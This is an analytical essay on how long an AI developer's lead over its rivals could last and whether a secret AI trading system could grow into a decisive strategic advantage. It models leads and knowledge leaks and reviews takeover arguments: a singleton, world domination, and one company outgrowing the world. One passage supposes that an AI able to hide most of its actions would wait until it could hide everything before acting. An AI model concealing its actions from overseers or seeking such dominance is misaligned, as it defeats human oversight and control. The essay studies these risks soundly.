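Even the news that something is possible helps rivals catch up. Suppose five approaches look equally promising, each costs $100 million to try, and only one works. A developer that tries them in random order will spend $300 million on average to find the one that works, while a rival that learns which one worked will spend only $100 million.

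The spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, is consistent with the idea that rivals catch up faster once they know an approach works. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without showing users its full reasoning. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open-weight reasoning model, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* Open-weight developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4. They were more experienced by 2024, so knowing that reasoning models worked can't explain all of the difference.

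If the system's owner traded in secret, rivals could not read about the system or copy its answers, but they could still hire the owner's staff, steal the system or build something similar.

### What slows rivals down

Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but a follower with more time can reach a similar level with less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used nearly seven times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, which scored almost the same eight and a half months later. The GPT-5 figure is speculative because OpenAI has not published it. DeepSeek may have needed less computing power because it used better methods, learned from rivals' models, or both.

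Running a model can take a lot of hardware too. The files for Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips, so a small firm can download such a model and still lack the hardware to run it.

US export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips. Many rented them in other Asian countries until the US tightened its rules on rentals. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai then delayed new models. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst had argued in October that Chinese progress cast doubt on how well the controls worked. The later delays weaken his case, but they don't show how much of the US lead comes from chips, because US developers were making distillation harder at the same time.

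Data can be another obstacle, though rivals can often buy it. The House committee found that American firms help supply the data that Chinese developers use for training. Rivals would find it much harder to buy the records of a secret trading system, such as its past orders and how prices reacted to them.

Restricting access also slows rivals. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws by itself, and at first gave only selected partners access. Rivals outside that group could not test the model or collect its answers. In October Anthropic described new defences against distillation of the models it sells, and DeepSeek reportedly now finds distillation harder.

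### Models that developers keep to themselves

The measured leads start when a developer releases a model, but its employees may have used it for months by then. The lead inside the companies is:

lead between internal models = public lead + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose a leader uses a model for four months before releasing it, and its follower waits one month. If the public lead is three months, the internal lead is six months. If both wait equally long, the public lead equals the internal lead.

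Developers rarely say when their staff first used a model, but other dates give a minimum delay:

- OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later.
- METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. If that was its first public model of similar ability, the public waited at least ten weeks.
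- OpenAI warned on 7 August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, which it was already using internally, might have reached its "critical" level of risk. It began releasing the model to selected organisations on 3 September, 27 days later.
- OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, in September 2026. On 6 October it published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by the same model, which it had still not released.

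The first open-weight model to match the score of the released version of o3 was Kimi K2.5, on 27 January 2026, 286 days after OpenAI released o3 and 403 days after it announced the model. Counting from the announcement is right only if the announced version was already as good as the released one.

In all four cases, the developer announced what its model could do before most people could use it. The companies had good reasons to do so, since impressive results attract customers and investors, and an early warning about software flaws gives people time to fix them. Publishing a proof also doesn't make it less valid, whereas a profitable trading strategy loses value when others learn of it. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how a developer would treat a system that made money by trading. They also exclude any ability that a developer successfully hid.

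Mythos Preview's effects were visible outside Anthropic. In June 2026, 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic had already told the public what the model could do. Without that announcement, outsiders would have seen an unusual number of disclosures about two months later and had to guess the cause.

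### Why the best model may not earn the most

A benchmark lead does not account for cost. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 $6.12. If a client paid $16 a task, a business using Opus would make 83 cents on each and one using GLM would make $9.88, even though GLM was four months behind. On harder tasks that only Opus could solve, the business using Opus would face no competition from GLM.

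Customers pay more for the leading models. Tom's Hardware reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were open-weight in August 2026. Yet closed models earned 96 per cent of spending there between May and September 2025. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but a rival can come close on benchmarks without coming close in revenue. Bloomberg Intelligence's analyst expects that price wars could keep the Chinese AI industry unprofitable until 2030.

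The link between benchmarks and trading profits may be even weaker. Barton and colleagues found no measurable difference in the quality of three leading models' trading decisions. Private data, fast execution and low fees might matter more than a few points on the ECI. The first company to build an AI system that beats the market could therefore be a trading firm using a model several months behind the frontier.

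## Whether a short lead could become a lasting one

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI's closest rival took about three months to match its best public models. At the current pace, a lead that short gives a company little lasting power. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that such a lead could give far more if AI began to improve much faster.

Bostrom argued that whether one project gets through the takeoff alone depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between projects. If it lasts days or weeks and the second project is months behind, the first will finish before the second has begun. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it at the same time. A takeoff of months or a few years could end either way. A project that got through alone might have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.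 It could then form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major problems of global coordination.

Grace's guide to the chapter lists other influences on the gap, including how easily ideas spread and whether governments regulate the winner or take its gains. One project can end up far ahead of another even if their takeoffs overlap. Suppose a takeoff lasts five years and capability doubles each time the remaining time halves. A leader with a four-month head start is at first only 7 per cent more capable than its rival. But when the leader has one month left, the rival has five, so the leader is five times as capable.

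### What a few months are worth

If capability doubles every d months and the follower is L months behind, then:

leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(L/d)

| Doubling time | 1-month lead | 4-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.26 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 1.19 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |

Capability here can be any measure that doubles over time, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. At that rate, OpenAI's average lead of 95 days would let its models complete tasks about 1.5 times as long as its closest rival's.

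The table keeps the lead fixed in months while progress speeds up, which may not happen. A follower that is four months behind when capability doubles every four months is one doubling behind. If shared discoveries then speed up both developers until capability doubles every month, the follower is still one doubling behind, so its lag shrinks to one month and the leader is twice as capable, not 16 times. The leader would be 16 times as capable only if its own system caused its speedup and the follower went through the same stages four months later.

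Bostrom expected this to happen after what he called the crossover, when a system's own work starts to contribute more to its improvement than outsiders do. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group as Grace's guide, reconstructs the argument from this formula:

growth in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. After the crossover, optimisation power grows with the system's own ability, so growth accelerates unless recalcitrance rises at a similar rate. The reconstruction assumes that recalcitrance doesn't rise much before superintelligence, and the person who wrote it doubts that the argument holds. Before the crossover, outsiders supply most of the improvement. Grace points out that this suggests the rest of the world is then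 improving about as fast as the leader.

### A model of leads and leaks

A simple model can show when a lead would stop growing. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let x be the natural logarithm of the leader's capability divided by the follower's, so that x is 0 when they are equal and about 0.69 when the leader is twice as capable. The leader's extra growth adds a to this gap each year, while rivals close it at a yearly rate s by hiring, copying and reading. Then:

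yearly change in x = a − s × x

The gap settles where the two terms are equal, at x = a/s.

| Leader's extra growth (a) | Rate at which rivals close the gap (s) | Final gap (x) | Leader's final capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.3 times the follower's |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 7.4 times |

A leader that permanently grows faster than its rivals doesn't pull away forever, because rivals have more to copy as the gap grows. Secrecy can still help the leader a lot. Halving the rate at which its knowledge leaks squares the final ratio between leader and rivals, so a steady advantage of 1.5 times would rise to about 2.2 times.

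The result changes if being ahead makes the leader grow faster. The leader's extra growth, a, then becomes b + f × x, where b is the extra growth it would have anyway and f is the strength of this feedback. The gap settles at b/(s − f). With b at 0.2 and s at 1, the leader ends up 1.2 times as capable without feedback, 1.5 times when f is 0.5, and 7.4 times when f is 0.9. The gap grows without limit, faster and faster, only if f is greater than 1, meaning that the lead adds to itself faster than leaking knowledge reduces it.

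Most of the disagreement about leads comes down to how large f and s would be.

### Many firms and many small improvements

Robin Hanson, an economist who spent nine years as an AI researcher, expects the feedback within any one firm to be weak. In his view, progress comes from many small improvements spread across many firms, so a firm that kept its own improvements secret would still need everyone else's. He accepts that a system's architecture, or overall design, can have wide effects. But he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another, and he thinks getting many details right matters much more.

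The transformer is one architecture that made a huge difference, but Google published it, so its rivals benefited too. A single important idea gives its discoverer a lasting lead only if nobody else learns of it or comes up with it independently.

In a contribution to Grace's guide, Paul Christiano estimated in 2014 that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Even that would bring its output to only about $10 trillion, a modest fraction of the world's. Frontier developers have since grown much larger. OpenAI's costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about $21 billion, or $84 billion a year, so a 120-fold increase in productivity would bring its output to the same $10 trillion. That is still an enormous increase, but much smaller than the one Christiano thought unlikely.

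Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* adds that somewhat weaker AI would come before extremely powerful AI and would already transform the world. His proposed test is that world output will double over a complete four-year period (growth of about 19 per cent a year) before it first doubles within a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the essay as a successor to Hanson's arguments and reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

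On this view, systems that earn slightly less than people would come first, and their profits would have drawn money into rival projects by the time any system out-earned people. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also expect a slow takeoff to leave several powerful groups, because the creators would probably license out copies of their system and competitors would have time to improve their own.

The AI industry of 2026 fits part of this prediction. Developers sell tens of billions of dollars' worth of access to systems that still need people's help, and this market supports several close competitors. But world output is growing far more slowly than 19 per cent a year. Christiano could still be right about what comes next, though these revenues aren't enough to show that he is.

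### Why small improvements could have sudden effects

Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He agreed that every powerful system has precursors, but not that the precursors must have similar effects. He argued that a system with 95 per cent of the necessary technology might have far less than 10 per cent of the impact. For example, chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have not come close to building a spaceship. Similarly, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, used mostly existing methods and still broke the trend in playing strength.

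Christiano explains the chimpanzee example by saying that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to improve more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution shows that a small change in design can greatly increase general ability, whatever evolution was selecting for. This one case shows that large jumps are possible, but gives little idea of how often developers would run into them.

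Yudkowsky also argued that the real-world effects of AI capability depend on thresholds. For example, an AI system that can hide only 95 per cent of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes months.

Trading has a similar threshold, because a system has to cover its costs. Suppose fees take 0.3 per cent of each trade and a system's average gain before fees rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. It can't trade profitably until the gain passes 0.3 per cent. As the gain rises from 0.4 to 0.5 per cent, the gain after fees doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, which by the earlier price-impact calculation raises profit eightfold. The system's profits would therefore appear suddenly even though its forecasts had improved gradually.

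This supports Yudkowsky on how abruptly a system could start to out-earn people, but not on how long it would be the only one. A rival whose forecasts were three months behind would cross the same threshold three months later, and its profits would rise just as suddenly. To pull further ahead, the leader would have to use those three months to speed up its own improvement. Yudkowsky thinks it could, because an AI system might redesign itself, and the improved version might then be even better at redesigning itself.

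### Hoarding discoveries

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's gradual picture but argued that a single project could still win. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI speeds progress up to 10 to 100 times its pace in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between about four months and three years might be enough.

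In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading project keeps its discoveries secret and uses everyone else's public ones. It always has more ideas to work with than any single rival, so it can pull ahead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they would still depend on people and human institutions. Investors could support the project for years while it sold little. He thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a takeoff.

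A developer that doesn't sell its technology gives up revenue, and in a fast-growing economy, rivals that sell theirs could soon afford much more computing power. The leader could sell its system's answers and keep its methods secret, as search engines do, but rivals could train their own systems on those answers, a technique called distillation.

Kokotajlo later found a more basic mistake and withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a leader has 100 secret ideas and its follower discovers 100 a year, the lead is one year. If the follower starts discovering 1,000 a year, the same 100 ideas give a lead of about five weeks.

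Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that enter a slip road three seconds apart. If both projects rely entirely on their own secret ideas, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were also pushing both cars. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the second car is soon much less than three seconds behind. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

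The shorter lead would matter less if the lead needed for domination also shrank, as Kokotajlo had assumed. But then the leader would gain nothing from faster progress. If a developer leads by one year but needs a 30-year lead, and everyone's progress becomes ten times as fast, its lead falls to about five weeks and the required lead to three years. It still has a thirtieth of the lead it needs.

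Kokotajlo still thinks that one company could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did a large enough share of the important research itself. He suggests that 30 per cent at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. That figure is a guess, but outsiders could watch for such an advantage by tracking how much of the progress that frontier developers rely on comes from inside one company.

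### Outgrowing everyone else

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines how a country could become dominant without a war. He suggests that after AGI, countries could use their output to build more AI systems and robots, which would produce still more output, so an economy would grow faster as it got larger. He describes the argument as speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

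The effect on a lead is easiest to see with two economies that don't trade or share technology. A starts with an output of 60 and B with 40, and each one's growth rate is proportional to its own output. If A starts out growing at 3.3 per cent a year, then:

| Year | A's output | B's output | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 15 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 24 | 300 | 86 | 78% |
| 29 | 1,800 | 113 | 94% |

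B stays 15 years behind A while the gap in their output becomes overwhelming, as in Kokotajlo's car example.

Trade makes it much harder for a single country to turn a short lead into a lasting one. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or group of allies would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the US could reach that share if it led in AI, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

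He finds the spread of technology a stronger objection. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to foreign factories, so many of the new robots would be built abroad, where other companies could take them apart and copy them. Stopping this would take a large, coordinated government effort and would reduce the American companies' sales.

Kokotajlo disagreed in a comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, which had been reposted to the forum LessWrong. He argued that if the leader's AI makes progress at 100 times the normal speed, human engineers elsewhere will still need months to copy a product, and by then it will be obsolete. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, and that copying is easier than inventing because it starts with more clues. They had been making different assumptions about how good the followers' AI would be. Kokotajlo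 agreed that copying might keep pace if it were about as good as the leader's, and Davidson agreed that copying might be too slow if the followers had to use AI that was six months behind.

Kokotajlo thought that with a six-month lead in such a fast takeoff, even a small country such as Israel might outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it. But when he tried to work out an example in which the US had more than ten times Israel's computing power, he decided that this advantage would let the US catch up quickly despite Israel's lead.

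Davidson considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more than half of the world's factories, machines and other physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion in total. If the company acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson himself estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months and take more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion. He later said the faster rate was more plausible if AI had already gone through a period of rapid self-improvement.

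The company would also need other firms' help. Davidson gives the example of ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and work with a rival instead. Kokotajlo thinks that a superintelligent system could get round this by hiring ASML's staff, buying parts from its suppliers or taking ASML over. That assumes the system is already far better than people at business, which is a much stronger claim than that it earns more than they do from trading.

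### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A runaway lead depends on strong feedback, most likely from AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the figures need independent checks.

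Even if these figures are accurate, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast if Claude instantly did the 26 per cent of the work it leads and everything else took as long as before. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half the work instantly, and to make research ten times as fast, it would have to do 90 per cent. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. It could also be smaller, since the work Claude leads still takes time, partly because experiments need computing power.

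Measured progress shows no clear sign of a runaway process. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress, according to one of its system cards (the reports a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks). The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at a fairly steady rate since September 2024, although spending and the use of AI in research have grown enormously. AI may contribute little to the research that matters most. Or it may contribute a lot, but further progress is getting harder, so developers need the extra help to keep up the same pace.

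Cunningham and colleagues similarly judged the feedback "not currently strong enough". That may change, since Anthropic's index went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. In a September 2026 paper reported by the Brazilian magazine Exame, more than 20 researchers warn that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations assume that recent trends continue, but the remaining work may be the hardest to automate.

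Rivals would benefit from AI researchers too, so strong feedback would not by itself let one developer extend its lead. The f in the model measures only the extra help the leader gets from having a better system. That extra help nearly disappears if the leader sells the system, because rivals can then use it in their own research. Keeping the system private preserves more of the advantage and leaks less knowledge. A developer that automated research before its rivals would therefore have a stronger reason for secrecy than one that had found a profitable way to trade.

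### Whether profits could buy a longer lead

The owner of a profitable system could also extend its lead by spending the profits on more computing power, but trading profits look too small to make much difference. The Medallion fund's $6.6 billion a year is about 8 per cent of what OpenAI was spending in late 2026.

Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro gives a very rough idea of how much time 8 per cent more computing power would save. OpenAI used about seven times as much computing power as DeepSeek, which reached nearly the same score eight and a half months later. If equal percentage increases in computing power save equal amounts of time, 8 per cent more would save about ten days. Adding three months to a lead would take about twice as much computing power, which would cost roughly another $84 billion a year if all of OpenAI's costs rose in proportion. In the earlier, already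 optimistic example, a system trading in 1,000 large markets earned $11.6 billion.

The estimate of ten days could easily be several times too high or too low, but even 50 days a year would not make a lead of a few months permanent while rivals were also buying more chips.

Investors can provide much larger sums. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share offering, close to the amount needed to double OpenAI's spending for a year. But an owner that kept its system secret, as in Ethan Mollick's scenario, could not use it to attract that money.

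Davidson suggests a leader might buy most of the world's AI computing power, either because it had attracted more investment or because its better methods let it earn more from each chip. Rivals would bid against it, and chip makers would have reason to keep more than one large customer. Governments would also notice, and Christiano thinks an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to take everyone else's.

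### Four ways it could happen

How long others have to respond depends on the lead and the delay before they notice. The following examples use a lead of three months or two years, and a delay of one month or one year. In each example, rivals are assumed to be able to match the system on their own, even if they don't know it exists.

| Noticed after | Lead | Takeoff | Diffusion | Time left before a rival matches the system |
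|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | Several developers probably go through it together | Fast and public | 2 months |
| 1 month | 2 years | One developer may finish first | Depends on sales, copying and government action | 23 months |
| 1 year | 3 months | Several developers may be in it before the public knows | Reaches rivals in secret | None: a rival matched it 9 months earlier |
| 1 year | 2 years | One developer may be far ahead when others notice | Little until others notice | 12 months |

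If others notice early and the lead is short, governments would have little time to act against the leader and would soon have several companies to deal with. Competition would probably reduce the leader's profits, but it could also make all the companies less careful. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that a country with a two-month lead over a hostile rival could not slow down for safety without risking its lead, while one with a two-year lead could use some of that time to make its systems safer. Companies would face the same pressure if each expected the winner to take most of the market.

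A long lead that others notice early gives governments the most time to respond, and they may need it. India's market regulator imposed a ban about 15 months after the first press reports about Jane Street's strategy. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would increase more than thirteenfold in that time.

A visible lead would also be hard to keep if other countries saw it as a threat. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if states realise early that a project will give its owner a decisive military advantage, they can interfere before that happens, through spying, cyberattacks or even military strikes on data centres. Their argument concerns national projects to build superintelligence, and a company that was merely very good at trading would be unlikely to provoke such a response. People might also see the system's success and do nothing. *How do takeoff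 speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* points out that as AI becomes obviously more capable than people, people could become more careful with it or hand over more decisions to it.

If the lead is short and others notice late, several developers could be earning money from similar systems while the public knows of none. In trading, they would compete for the same profits, so some might see their returns fall without knowing why. If a government then found one system, seizing it or shutting it down would have little effect on the others.

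The owner has the best chance of lasting dominance if its lead is long and others notice it late. If capability doubled every four months, the system would be eight times as capable by the time others noticed it, a year after it first out-earned people. If capability doubled every month, the system would be about 4,000 times as capable by then, and the year before a rival caught up might be of little use to anyone else. *Situational Awareness* argues that a lead of months could be decisive in such a rapid takeoff, because it could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

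This outcome requires several unlikely things at once. The owner would have to keep the secret for a year while its staff, suppliers and trading partners all had some of the evidence. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would probably be too large to hide at all. Other developers would have to fail to find the same methods independently, even though several already train similar models. AI would also have to speed up AI research much more than it appeared to in 2026, and do so at one company well before the others.
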